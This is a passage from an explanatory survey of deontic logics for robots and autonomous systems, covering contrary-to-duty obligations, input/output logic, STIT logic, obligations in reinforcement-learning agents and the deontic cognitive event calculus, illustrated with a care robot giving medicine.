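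José Carmo and Andrew Jones distinguish what ideally ought to be done from what actually ought to be done. In their logic, the robot ideally ought to give the medicine and not report, but actually ought to report. An actual obligation follows from a conditional one only when the condition is fixed and the robot can still either do or not do the required act. But a condition can count as fixed because of what the agent has decided. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that an agent could then escape an obligation by deciding to violate it. This would be a serious defect in a planner, because a robot that decided at half past eight to skip Ann's dose would lose its actual duty to give it. An engineer can avoid this by counting the dose as missed only when the robot can no longer give it.

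Carmo and Jones revised their system several times, most recently in 2022. In *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, Kjos-Hanssen (2026) found a fault in the latest version. His example uses exam grades, but the argument also applies to medicine. Suppose there are four possible outcomes: the robot gives the dose on time, gives it late, withholds it and reports that, or withholds it silently.

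1. Given that the dose is on time or late, it ought to be on time.
2. Given that the robot withholds the dose, it ought to report that.
3. So in each of those two contexts, it ought to be that the dose is on time or the robot withholds it and reports.
4. If something is obligatory in two contexts, it is obligatory when they are combined, so line 3's disjunction is obligatory given all four outcomes.
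5. An obligation carries over to any narrower context in which it is still possible to meet it, so the disjunction is also obligatory given that the dose is not on time.
6. Once the dose is not on time, the only way to satisfy the disjunction is to withhold the dose and report.

A robot running five minutes late would therefore be obliged to keep the medicine from Ann. Kjos-Hanssen checked his results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, so the fault is in the axioms. Ranking the outcomes avoids this obligation because step 5 no longer holds. If a late dose is the best of the three remaining outcomes, the robot ought to give it. Kjos-Hanssen also proved that in the strongest version of the 1997 system, the only models with a real obligation have one forbidden world and no duty except to avoid it.

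He quotes the legal theorist Jaap Hage, who doubted that one logic could cover both what would be ideal and what someone should do in the real world, unless it handled them in separate parts. Loewer and Belzer's system does separate them, using the ranking for the ideal and the time-indexed operator for the present.

### Norms as rules

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, does without a ranking. It treats a conditional norm as a rule and not as a formula that could be true or false. Each norm is a pair (a, x), where a is the condition and x is what the norm requires. The care robot has three:

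- (⊤, m): in any case, give the medicine.
- (m, ¬r): if the medicine is given, do not report a missed dose.
- (¬m, r): if the medicine is not given, report a missed dose.

In the simplest version, the program takes the known facts as input, works out their logical consequences, finds every pair whose condition is among those consequences, and collects what those pairs require. The output is everything that follows logically from these requirements. In another version, the program feeds the output back in as further input, which amounts to deontic detachment. Before nine, with no relevant facts, this version yields m, and feeding m back in yields ¬r.

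After the missed dose, the input is ¬m. The simple version yields both m and r, which is the pragmatic oddity again. Makinson and van der Torre added a constraint that the program keep as many norms as it can while the output stays consistent with the input. Any set containing (⊤, m) yields m, which contradicts the input, so the program leaves that norm out. The other two remain and yield r, so the robot ought to report.

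This answers Loewer and Belzer's objection more directly than a ranking can, because the method takes the facts as input and produces an instruction. The robot can also still detect the violation. If it also runs the program without the constraint, the output still contains m, and comparing that output with the input shows which duty the robot has broken. In a survey of test cases and inference patterns for deontic logics, Parent and van der Torre list violation detection as a separate pattern, alongside both kinds of detachment. Since a fact does not automatically reappear in the output, the robot does not conclude that it ought to have missed the dose.

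The method has weaknesses of its own. When two norms conflict, as when Ann is asleep behind a closed door, the program can restore consistency by leaving out either one, and the engineer must add priorities or accept only what both choices support. The result also depends on what counts as a fact. If the robot enters ¬m as a prediction at five to nine, the program will have it report a missed dose that it could still give. (Makinson and van der Torre also used input/output logic to analyse permission, a subject for a later section.)

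### Violated duties in artificial agents

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* gives a working program for Chisholm's puzzle. When a violation occurs, the program switches off the constraint that represents the broken duty. Given that Jones does not go, the only acceptable world is one where he does not tell his neighbours he is coming. The program also handles the dogs and the warning sign, and applies the same method to exceptions, such as being allowed to eat asparagus with one's fingers.

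Switching off a duty is a good way to avoid contradictions, but it discards information. Once there are dogs, the constraint against dogs has no effect, so if a robot used this program for wet floors, it would put up the sign but no longer be required to mop. An engineer could keep a separate record of broken constraints, since the program can name each one.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, checked a contrary-to-duty obligation in a simulated drone that carries biohazardous material across a windy city. The drone's moves succeed 70% of the time. It had a duty to be at a checkpoint after its next move with a probability of at least 0.7. If it slipped north towards a children's playground instead, it acquired a duty to be back at the start one move later with a probability of at least 0.6. The researchers forced the drone north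 and used a program to verify that the new duty held from there. The two duties are separated in time by one step, as in Loewer and Belzer's system.

In this logic, though, an agent ought to do whatever all of its highest-reward strategies guarantee. The drone had a duty to reach the checkpoint because the researchers had put a high reward there. A designer can therefore use the check to find out what a reward function requires the drone to do after a violation, but not whether the reward function reflects the right norms.

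Language models could take over translating norms into formulas. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) had GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model translate 103 short arguments into four logics. A theorem prover tested each argument, and when the proof failed, the model revised its explanation up to three times. GPT-4o did best with SDL, reaching a valid explanation in 77.67% of cases. The two dyadic logics, one based on a ranking and the other on Carmo and Jones's system, led to more malformed formulas.

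This is weak evidence for using SDL in a robot. The arguments were mostly about weighing reasons in bioethics and about ordinary logical and commonsense inference, so a high score does not show that SDL can handle a missed dose. Both models are also old. Better models should mostly avoid malformed formulas, but Chisholm's contradiction would remain however well they wrote SDL.

*Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) adds obligations to the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about how actions change the world, but leaves violations and contrary-to-duty obligations to future work. It proposes to mark each violation explicitly and let it trigger a further duty. The deontic cognitive event calculus, which a later section describes, already has an obligation operator that takes a condition.

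*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) found several such duties in the EU's main AI law, and some involve more than one party. For example, when an organisation that assesses AI systems breaks its obligations, a further obligation arises that involves the authority overseeing it. The nursing home needs norms like this too. Once the robot has reported the missed dose, the nurse ought to decide whether Ann should have it late, but O(B/A) has no term for the nurse.

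## What an agent ought to do, as against what ought to be

In SDL, "it ought to be that the robot sees to it that Ann gets her medicine" only describes how things should turn out. It names the robot but does not assign it the obligation. Bringsjord and colleagues stress that "the robot ought to see to it that p" means something different, and they chose a STIT logic (named after "sees to it that"), which distinguishes the two.

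### Moments, histories and choices

A STIT model is a tree. Each point in it is a moment, and each complete path into the future is a history. Suppose that at nine the care robot can either offer Ann her pills or stay at its charger:

```
nine o'clock
├─ offer the pills
│   ├─ Ann swallows them ............. h1
│   └─ Ann refuses (five past nine)
│       ├─ report the refusal ........ h2
│       └─ say nothing ............... h3
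└─ stay at the charger
    ├─ the nurse offers the pills .... h4
    └─ nobody offers them ............ h5
```

An agent's choices at a moment divide the histories that are still possible. Offering the pills leaves h1, h2 and h3 open, and staying at the charger leaves h4 and h5 open. The robot r sees to it that A, written [r]A, if A is true in every history that its choice leaves open.

In h1 the robot sees to it that somebody offers Ann her pills, because somebody offers them in all the histories its choice leaves open: h1, h2 and h3. Somebody also offers them in h4, but the robot does not see to it there, because its choice also leaves open h5, in which nobody offers them. The robot never sees to it that Ann swallows the pills, even in h1, because she could have refused.

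This operator resembles one that Brian Chellas introduced in 1968. Oddly, it implies that the robot sees to it that two and two make four, because that is true in every history. A stricter "deliberative" version therefore also requires A to be avoidable, meaning that A is false in some history still open at that moment.

Two conditions keep the tree realistic. First, agents cannot choose between histories that have not yet divided, so at nine the robot cannot pick h2 over h3. Second, when several agents choose at the same moment, every combination of their choices must be possible. If only one robot fits through a door, "go through" cannot be an option for two robots at once, so the engineer has to write "try to go through" instead.

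### Horty's rule

In *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), the philosopher John Horty gave each history a number for how good it is and defined obligation by comparing choices. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, set out his rule, which works like this:

1. List every combination of choices that the other agents might make.
2. One choice dominates another if, for every such combination, all its outcomes are at least as good as all the other's, and the same is not true in reverse.
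3. The agent ought to see to it that A, written ⊙[r]A, if every undominated choice guarantees A.

By contrast, O[r]A ("it ought to be that r sees to it that A") is true if [r]A holds in all the best histories still open. The two can differ when the outcome depends on what another agent does. Suppose Ann has slid halfway out of her chair, with a robot on each side of her. Each robot can lift or wait for the nurse. If both lift, she is safe at once. If only one lifts, she falls. If both wait, she is uncomfortable until the nurse comes.

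| | Robot 2 lifts | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 lifts | 10 | 0 |
| Robot 1 waits | 0 | 5 |

Both robots lift in the best outcome, so it ought to be that Robot 1 lifts. But lifting is better for Robot 1 only if Robot 2 lifts too; otherwise, waiting is better. Neither choice dominates, so Robot 1 is obligated neither to lift nor to wait. A robot that acted on "it ought to be that Robot 1 lifts" might drop Ann. Horty also defined obligations for groups. As a group, the two robots ought to lift, because together they can guarantee the best outcome.

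The verdicts can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose either robot can lock the drug cabinet, and the outcome is worth 10 if at least one does and 0 if neither does. For Robot 1, locking dominates not locking, because it is just as good if Robot 2 locks the cabinet and better if Robot 2 doesn't. So Robot 1 ought to lock it. But in one of the best outcomes Robot 2 locks it alone, so "it ought to be that Robot 1 locks the cabinet" is false.

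A small change in the values can remove this second obligation. If a wasted trip subtracts one point, so that the outcome is worth 9 when both robots lock the cabinet, locking no longer dominates. Neither robot then has a duty to lock the cabinet, although it still ought to be locked.

Yuko Murakami gave axioms for Horty's logic in 2004. Bringsjord and colleagues report that Murakami also showed it to be decidable, meaning a program can always determine in finite time whether a formula is a theorem. They used Murakami's version for their two intensive-care robots.

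### Traffic rules for autonomous cars

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied Horty's logic, which they call dominance act utilitarianism, to self-driving cars. Engineers usually write requirements for such cars in temporal logic, which has operators for "at every future moment" and "at some future moment". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that a car may change lanes without seeing to it, for instance by skidding, and that neither changing lanes nor seeing to it settles whether the car ought to. They add that writing "ought" as the temporal "always" would make every violation a contradiction, just as storing a norm as a bare fact does.

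That argument shows only that "ought" does not mean "always". An engineer could instead add a letter that stands for "violation" and write norms with it, as Lorini did in a STIT logic with time. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas have a better argument, about where new obligations come from. In their example, a car is behind a slower one and can stay in its lane or overtake in the opposite lane. Every history in which it stays is worth more than every history in which it pulls out, so it ought to stay. If it pulls out anyway, the best histories left are those in which it gets back quickly, so it now ought to change lanes within two time steps, even though nobody wrote a separate rule for a car in the wrong lane.

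Under the same definition, everything that the optimal choices guarantee is obligatory. If staying in lane also limits the motor's energy use, the car ought to limit that use, even if the engineer didn't consider energy when setting the values.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) shows that obligations do not always carry over from one moment to the next. Suppose the robot ought to visit Ann today or tomorrow, but makes a choice that rules out today. In this logic, it follows that the robot must visit tomorrow only if today's choice was optimal, although most people would draw that conclusion without the condition. If the choice wasn't optimal, the robot may have no duty to visit tomorrow, because something else may be better given the values of the remaining histories.

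Their main case study was Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), six rules from Intel's Mobileye division meant to prevent all accidents if every car follows them. They encoded four of the rules and left out two as too vague, including the rule that a car must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

The rule "do not hit someone from behind" has two encodings. The first obliges the car to see to it that there is no such collision. This obligation lapses if a crash is already unavoidable, because no choice can then guarantee its absence. The second obliges the car to refrain from deliberately bringing a collision about, which it does trivially if the crash is unavoidable. The 2020 paper prefers the second encoding, whereas the 2021 paper counts the automatic lapse as a merit of the first. The second is a weak requirement, since a car that follows much too closely does not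 guarantee a crash and so does not violate it.

The obvious encoding of the rule "right of way is given, not taken" obliges each car not to proceed unless all the others have given way. But in this logic, if a car ought to ensure A or B, and A has become impossible, it ought to ensure B. A car that is sliding on a wet road and cannot stop would therefore be obliged to make all the others give way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call this unreasonable and switch to "if the car has not been granted right of way, it does not proceed". This does not seem to solve the problem, because the new version is equivalent to "the car does not proceed or it has been granted right of way". A car that cannot stop would still be obliged to ensure that it has right of way.

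A driver need not wait forever for a perfect gap. The 2020 encoding of this rule obliges a car that wants to change lanes not to insist on waiting for right of way, so the car must sometimes force its way in. The 2021 encoding replaces the obligation with a permission, so a cautious car may still wait.

They also encoded the rule against cutting in recklessly. Their most serious criticism is of a principle behind RSS, that a car is responsible only for accidents between itself and another car. A driver who keeps braking hard may cause the car behind to do the same, and a third car may then hit that second car. In STIT logic, refraining from refraining from something is the same as doing it. So if a car is permitted to refrain from refraining from helping to cause such an accident, it is permitted to help cause it.

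The equivalence is sound, but the formula fits the example poorly. A car "sees to" an accident only if its choice guarantees the accident, and hard braking rarely guarantees that two other cars will collide. Braking makes a collision more likely, and the logic has no operator for that.

### Checking whether a controller has an obligation

Engineers seldom draw a tree of histories. They usually describe a controller as an automaton, a finite set of states with actions that lead from one to another. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas put a number on each transition and choose a way to combine the numbers along a run. For example, the value of a run could be the shortest time to collision that occurs in it. Their program then checks whether the car ought to see to it that A:

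1. For each action available now, build a copy of the automaton that has to start with that action.
2. Compute the best and worst value of any run of that copy.
3. Discard an action if its best value is below another action's worst value.
4. For each remaining action, use an ordinary temporal-logic checker to test whether A holds in every run.
5. Report the obligation only if every remaining action passes.

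Suppose the shortest time to collision is between 4 and 9 seconds if the car keeps its lane, between 3 and 6 if it brakes, and between 1 and 2 if it overtakes. The program discards overtaking. If keeping the lane and braking both guarantee that the car stays out of the opposite lane, the car ought to stay out of it.

Comparing whole ranges in this way is simpler than Horty's rule when other agents are involved. Horty compares two actions separately for each thing the other agents might do, so he can discard an action even if its range overlaps with that of a better one.

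The running time is at most proportional to 2σ(|T| + c + |T|·2^|φ|), where σ is the largest number of transitions out of any state, |T| is the size of the automaton, c is the time needed to find the best and worst values, and |φ| is the length of the temporal formula. A longer formula is therefore a much bigger problem than a bigger automaton, since ten extra symbols can multiply the last term by about a thousand. For a conditional obligation, the program also has to follow the runs far enough to see whether the condition holds, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of steps it follows.

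The program checks whether a controller has an obligation, not whether the controller meets it. When Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried it on a published controller for joining and leaving a motorway, they found that the car had no obligation to avoid collisions, because another driver could hit it whatever it did, so no action guaranteed safety. The only exception was the state where the car had given up on entering.

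They then changed the model so that the cars would collide at the merge only if both were aggressive, and gave yielding a high value. The car now had an obligation to avoid a collision in the next step. When they changed the numbers again to make not yielding optimal, the car lost that obligation and gained permission to drive aggressively.

### Adding probabilities

Dominance is a poor guide when an agent knows how likely the outcomes are. In the version of the cabinet example where a wasted trip lowers the score by a point, dominance gives Robot 1 no duty to lock the cabinet, even if Robot 2 is almost certainly broken. Similarly, it gives a car no duty to avoid a crash if there is a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody will hit the car whatever it does.

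The usual reply is to replace dominance with expected value, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An agent then ought to see to a result if every action with the highest expected value guarantees it. If Robot 2 locks the cabinet with probability p, locking is worth 9p + 10(1 − p) to Robot 1, and not locking is worth 10p. So Robot 1 ought to lock the cabinet as long as p is less than 10/11.

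Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used this version for their drone in a windy city, and extended it from single actions to whole strategies because a trained agent normally follows one policy throughout. On a laptop-class processor, their program took 21 to 25 seconds to check each reported obligation on a model with 50,000 states and over three million transitions. They assume that there is only one best policy, and their program breaks ties arbitrarily, so if two policies are equally good, it can report an obligation that only one of them fulfils.

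They also changed the drone's policy so that it would avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75, a duty that its rewards did not support. The fastest route to the hospital was worth 142 but passed the playground. Their best method raised the probability of avoiding the playground whenever it was below 0.75 and otherwise improved the reward. The policy's value settled near 120. The probability hovered around 0.75, so an engineer would need to make sure that the final policy met the threshold.

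Expected value also raises the question of whose probabilities to use. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, describe an anaesthetist whose patient dies after she gives the anaesthetic, because the chart wrongly implied an empty stomach. The paper keeps Horty's obligation, which depends on the actual situation, and adds one that depends on the agent's beliefs. By the added standard, the anaesthetist ought to have given the anaesthetic, which helps explain why she is not to blame. Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, likewise derives obligations from expected value when agents have incomplete information.

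### Where the values come from

Like the drone's duty to reach the checkpoint, the obligations in all these versions are only as good as the values they are based on. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, try to separate a robot's task from its norms. Their example is a home care robot that gets a higher reward for finishing three jobs quickly: reminding someone to take medicine, helping with the shower and making breakfast. The norms are that breakfast follows the shower on most days, that medicine follows breakfast except on fasting days, and that the person may linger over coffee. It would be hard to put all of this into one reward, so they write the norms as a logical constraint and search for the policy that earns the most reward while satisfying it.

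The search starts from a policy that satisfies the constraint. It then changes one action at a time, using only actions that keep the probability of compliance high enough. The search provably ends at a policy that no single permitted change can improve, though a better policy may exist. On a harder task in a six-state model, the search with added random exploration found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

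Makarova and Abbas also identify a circularity in this approach. Obligations in their logic are supposed to come from values, so a norm that the task's reward doesn't support must come from a second set of values. If simple step-by-step rewards cannot supply these values, somebody has to decide which whole histories are best, and that requires stating the norms.

Other logics do without the numbers. In Rong and Ding (2025), *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, the model marks at least one of each agent's possible actions as allowed at every moment, and the agent ought to see to whatever each of its allowed actions guarantees. The logic is decidable and can express duties that last until some event, such as paying interest until the loan is repaid. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) also avoids numbers and starts from what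 is ideal for each agent. In its weakest system, the agents may be unable to achieve the ideal, even together. Horty's rule excludes this because an agent with finitely many choices always has an undominated one.

Marking actions directly makes the engineer's decision visible but no easier. Rong and Ding assume that what an agent ought to do at a moment does not depend on what the others do at the same moment. The engineer must therefore decide whether Robot 1 may lift when Ann is halfway out of her chair, without knowing whether Robot 2 will lift too. If lifting is the only allowed action for both robots, Ann is safe when both comply. But if one fails to lift, the other is still obliged to, and lifting alone makes her fall.

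## Joining obligation to knowledge, belief and events

Robot 1 should lift Ann only if Robot 2 lifts too, so what it ought to do depends on what it knows about Robot 2. Many of the care robot's duties also depend on what it knows or believes. If the nurse gave Ann her medicine at ten to nine and the robot doesn't know, it will follow its first norm and give her a second dose. To apply the norm about entering rooms, it must rely on its beliefs about Ann's consent. Before it reports a missed dose, it may also need to know whether the nurse already knows about it.

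Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) argue in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* that the beliefs that matter are the ones an agent has when it acts. A robot that gives the medicine at nine and learns of the nurse's dose at ten did not knowingly give too much. The logic therefore has to record who believes what, and when. Bringsjord's laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute developed a logic that does this, the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), which combines an obligation operator with operators for knowledge, belief, perception and intention, and with a theory of events.

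### Why knowledge needs an operator

An engineer might start by treating "knows" as an ordinary predicate of first-order logic, which adds names, predicates and the words "all" and "some" to propositional logic. In first-order logic, two names for the same thing are interchangeable. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, show the trouble this causes for an agent a who is investigating a killing:

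1. K(a, Killer(owner(knife))) (premise: a knows that the owner of the knife is the killer)
2. ¬K(a, Killer(Moe)) (premise: a does not know that Moe is the killer)
3. Moe = owner(knife) (premise)
4. K(a, Killer(Moe)) (lines 1 and 3, swapping equal terms)

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other, yet all three premises can be true, because *a* may not know who owns the knife. The care robot has the same problem if it knows that the resident in room 12 needs her pills but doesn't know that Ann is in room 12.

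Logicians call a context intensional if swapping equal terms inside it can turn a true statement into a false one. DCEC therefore makes K a modal operator, like O, and blocks the swap inside it. But DCEC also contains the ordinary rules of first-order logic, which would otherwise allow the swap. Its theorem prover, ShadowProver, therefore replaces each modal formula with a single letter before doing any first-order reasoning, so those rules can't swap the names inside the formula.

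The knife argument is a good reason to use some modal operator, but not a reason to prefer DCEC to its rivals. A logic of possible worlds also blocks line 4, because somebody other than Moe owns the knife in some of the worlds that agent a cannot rule out.

### Events and what they change

For time and change, DCEC uses the event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot published in 1986. It describes the world with fluents, which are conditions that events can start or end, such as "Ann's pills are on her tray". Its main predicates are:

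- happens(e, t): event e happens at time t.
- initiates(e, f, t): if e happens at t, it starts fluent f.
- terminates(e, f, t): if e happens at t, it ends fluent f.
- holds(f, t): fluent f is true at t.
- clipped(t1, f, t2): some event between t1 and t2 ends f.

Bello, Licato and Bringsjord use three axioms in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*. One defines "clipped", and another lets fluents that are true at the start continue until something ends them. The third makes a fluent that an event initiates hold at a later time if nothing clips it in between.

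Suppose the robot puts Ann's pills on her tray at 8:50. It can work out whether they are there at 9:00:

1. happens(load, 8:50) (premise)
2. initiates(load, onTray, 8:50) (premise)
3. No event between 8:50 and 9:00 terminates onTray. (premise)
4. ¬clipped(8:50, onTray, 9:00) (line 3 and the definition of "clipped")
5. holds(onTray, 9:00) (lines 1, 2 and 4, and the third axiom, since 8:50 is before 9:00)

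Line 3 is the doubtful one. Programs that use the event calculus usually assume that the only events are the ones on record, so new information can overturn a conclusion. If the robot learns that Tom took the pills at 8:55, it has to withdraw line 5. Logicians call this non-monotonic reasoning. The assumption is risky in a nursing home, where many things happen that the robot doesn't see.

These axioms can prove that a fluent holds but never that it doesn't. The robot needs another axiom to conclude at ten past nine that the tray is empty because Ann has taken her pills.

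Consent can be treated as a fluent that Ann's "yes" initiates and her "no" terminates, so an hour-old consent still holds unless she has since said no. The RAIR Lab's page *the deontic cognitive event calculus dcec* explains that treating the robot's beliefs as fluents fails for the same reason as the knife example. *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018) notes that the situation calculus could replace the event calculus.

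### The language of DCEC

DCEC grew out of a calculus that Arkoudas and Bringsjord used in 2009 to model false beliefs. According to *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021), that calculus had no deontic operators. DCEC has had several versions. The description here follows the one in *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues, 2024) and covers older versions only where they differ in a way that matters.

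Every term has a sort, much as variables in many programming languages have types. The sorts are agents, moments, fluents, events, action types and actions. An action type is something abstract, such as giving Ann her medicine. When an agent does it, the result is an action, which counts as an event. So happens(action(robot, give), 9:00) means that the robot gives Ann her medicine at nine.

| Formula | Meaning |
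|---|---|
| P(a, t, φ) | At t, a perceives that φ |
| K(a, t, φ) | At t, a knows that φ |
| B(a, t, φ) | At t, a believes that φ |
| C(t, φ) | At t, everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on |
| S(a, b, t, φ) | At t, a tells b that φ |
| D(a, t, φ) | At t, a desires that φ |
| I(a, t, φ) | At t, a intends that φ |
| O(a, t, φ, χ) | At t, a ought to do χ if φ |

Operators can stand inside one another, so K(robot, 9:05, B(nurse, 9:05, φ)) means that the robot knows the nurse believes φ.

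The obligation operator takes four arguments: the agent who has the duty, the time at which the agent has it, a condition φ, and a formula χ for what the agent must or must not do. The condition can be any formula. χ must be either happens(action(a*, α), t′), which describes an act by the agent and has its own time t′, or the negation of such a formula, which makes the duty a prohibition. The asterisk means that the agent thinks of itself as "I". Bello and colleagues' older grammar did not allow negation in χ, so it could not express a prohibition directly.

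Let m stand for happens(action(robot*, give), 9:00) and r for happens(action(robot*, report), 9:06). The norm about missed doses becomes O(robot, 9:05, ¬m, r), which means that at 9:05 the robot ought to report at 9:06 if it did not give the medicine at 9:00. This formula includes the agent, the act and the times, all of which SDL leaves out. But no rule extends a duty from one moment to the next, so an engineer who wants a duty to last must state it for every moment.

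The grammar allows duties to act but not duties to bring about a state of affairs. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord break this restriction in their own 2017 example, where an agent ought to ensure that two people on a trolley track stay alive.

DCEC also has no permission operator. An engineer can write the SDL definition of permission, ¬O(robot, t, φ, ¬χ), but has to add such formulas as premises, because the calculus offers almost no way to prove that a duty is absent. The obligation operator also has no argument for the person to whom the agent owes the duty. Ann can appear in the action type, as in give(Ann), but that only identifies who gets the pills, and the robot might owe the duty to her doctor.

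### From perception to intention

DCEC calls its rules inference schemata. These ones do most of the work for a robot:

- **Perception to knowledge:** if a perceives that φ, then a knows that φ.
- **Knowledge to belief:** if a knows that φ, then a believes that φ.
- **Knowledge to truth:** if a knows that φ, then φ.
- **Closure:** an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, both then and later. The same goes for belief.
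- **Communication:** if s tells h that φ, then h believes that s believes φ.
- **Duty to intention (R14):** from B(a, t, φ), B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ)) and O(a, t, φ, χ), infer K(a, t, I(a, t, χ)).

R14 is a form of factual detachment, but it yields an intention instead of an unconditional obligation. The agent must believe that the condition holds, even if it doesn't. The obligation must actually hold, and the agent must also believe that it does. For a small fragment of DCEC, Govindarajulu and colleagues use a simpler rule that gives the agent a goal whenever it believes that both the obligation and its condition hold.

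At 9:05 the robot's camera shows that the nine o'clock compartment of the pill dispenser is still full. Let f stand for holds(full, 9:05). The robot can reason as follows:

1. P(robot, 9:05, f) (premise, from the camera)
2. K(robot, 9:05, m → ¬f) (premise: giving the dose empties the compartment)
3. O(robot, 9:05, ¬m, r) (premise: the norm)
4. B(robot, 9:05, O(robot, 9:05, ¬m, r)) (premise: the robot believes it has this duty)
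5. K(robot, 9:05, f) (line 1, perception to knowledge)
6. K(robot, 9:05, ¬m) (lines 2 and 5, closure)
7. B(robot, 9:05, ¬m) (line 6, knowledge to belief)
8. K(robot, 9:05, I(robot, 9:05, r)) (lines 3, 4 and 7, R14)
9. I(robot, 9:05, r) (line 8, knowledge to truth)

So the robot intends to report the missed dose, and the proof is a readable record of why.

The first step assumes that the robot's camera is never wrong. The robot knows whatever it perceives, and whatever it knows is true. If glare on the lens makes an empty compartment look full, the robot "knows" something false, and a correct record from the nurse will contradict it. Bringsjord and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with an inductive version of DCEC, in which beliefs have strengths from −5 to 5. Perceiving something yields a belief of strength 4 ("evident"), hearing it from somebody yields strength 1 ("more likely than not"),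 and a conclusion is as strong as the weakest belief behind it. But they add these rules to DCEC's own, so the robot still knows everything it perceives unless the engineer also deletes the old perception rule.

The communication rule is more cautious. If Ann tells the robot that it may come in, the robot believes that Ann believes it may. To conclude that she has consented, the robot needs a further premise, such as that residents are right about their own consent. The rule itself assumes that people say only what they believe.

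Closure is a strong idealisation, since no robot has time to draw every conclusion. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge this and suggest that it suits organisations and other deliberate agents. A worse problem is that closure preserves every belief forever. Suppose that at eight the robot believes Ann will be asleep at nine, and at nine it sees her awake. It now holds two contradictory beliefs, so by closure it believes everything, including the condition of every duty it has. By R14, it then intends to carry out all of these duties, whether or not they apply. The inductive version avoids this for graded beliefs, because a belief lapses once the robot can prove that it no longer holds it, and the robot draws conclusions only from mutually consistent beliefs.

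### "I myself"

Suppose the nurse's schedule assigns Ann's medicine to unit 7, and the robot is unit 7 but doesn't know it. The robot may believe that unit 7 ought to give the medicine and still do nothing. The philosopher John Perry described a case like this in 1979. He followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, and had no reason to look in his own trolley until he realised that he was making the mess.

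Bello and colleagues use a version of the calculus, DCEC\*, that marks first-person thoughts with an asterisk, a notation they take from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda. In DCEC\*, R14 requires the robot to believe O(robot\*, …), meaning that it itself has the duty. The 2017 and 2024 versions keep the asterisk on the act but drop it from the agent who has the duty. If the formulas call the robot "unit 7", their R14 as printed would have it intend to give the medicine as soon as it believed that unit 7 ought to, even if it did not know that it was unit 7.

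### Duties that cannot fail

The most serious problem comes from combining R13 and R14. R13 leads from I(a, t, happens(action(a*, α), t′)) to P(a, t, happens(action(a*, α), t′)), so an agent perceives itself doing whatever it intends. Suppose that at 8:55 the robot has a duty to give Ann her medicine at nine, believes it has this duty, and believes the duty's condition is met.

1. I(robot, 8:55, m) (R14, then knowledge to truth)
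2. P(robot, 8:55, m) (line 1, R13)
3. K(robot, 8:55, m) (line 2, perception to knowledge)
4. m (line 3, knowledge to truth)

The robot can therefore prove at 8:55 that it will give the medicine at nine. If the dispenser then jams, the log contains ¬m, which contradicts that conclusion, and every formula follows from the contradiction. Writing the norm with O was supposed to prevent this problem, which also arose when an engineer stored the norm as the bare fact m.

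Together, R13 and R14 imply that an agent carries out every duty that it has and believes it has, provided that the duty is to perform an action and the agent believes its condition holds. Classical logic also lets the robot use the contrapositive of R14. If it believes that it has the duty and that the condition holds, but lacks the intention to act, it can prove that it has no such duty.

This was probably unintended. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola 2019) reproduces a 2014 definition of akrasia, or weakness of will, that the laboratory formalised in DCEC\*. An akratic agent believes that it ought to do one thing but does something incompatible because it wants to. Under R13 and R14, akrasia is contradictory whenever the agent really has the duty and believes that the duty's condition holds. Bello and colleagues also simulate a robot with a virus that makes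 it attack an injured comrade whenever it intends to help. The example makes sense only if the robot can intend to help and fail to. They also have a separate rule by which an intention leads to action only if the robot is not busy with something else, a condition that R13 would make pointless.

R13 may be meant to say that an agent that intends an act and performs it is aware of performing it. Adding "a performs the act" as a premise would remove the contradiction. But R13 is also useful because it derives belief from intention. The robot ought to check the label if it gives the medicine, and R14 can turn this obligation into an intention before nine only if the robot already believes that it will give the medicine. A rule like R13 would supply that belief, provided the robot could drop it when the dispenser jammed.

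### Conflicting duties

When Ann is asleep behind her door at nine, the robot has a duty to go in and a duty not to. If it believes both conditions hold, R14 makes it intend to enter and intend not to enter. DCEC has no rule that combines intentions and no axiom against conflicting duties, so this alone is not a contradiction. The robot can't fulfil both duties, but it doesn't conclude that it has an unrelated duty, such as unlocking the drug cabinet.

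R13 applies to intended acts but not to intended omissions, so the robot can then prove that it enters. A duty to act would always override a prohibition, although nobody chose that priority. If both duties are duties to act, such as giving medicine at nine in two different rooms, the robot can use R13 to prove that it does both, which contradicts its knowledge that it can't. With a repaired R13, Bello and colleagues' rule about busy robots would ensure that the robot does something at nine, but the engineer still has to rank the norms to determine what it does.

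DCEC avoids the paradoxes of SDL in a similar way. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord credit the conditional obligation operator with blocking the standard contradictions, but the absence of rules seems to matter more. The 2024 version has no rule that derives one obligation from another, so the arguments of Ross and Prior cannot be constructed. It also loses inheritance, so a ban on entering does not imply a ban on entering with flowers if the engineer has made entering with flowers a separate action type.

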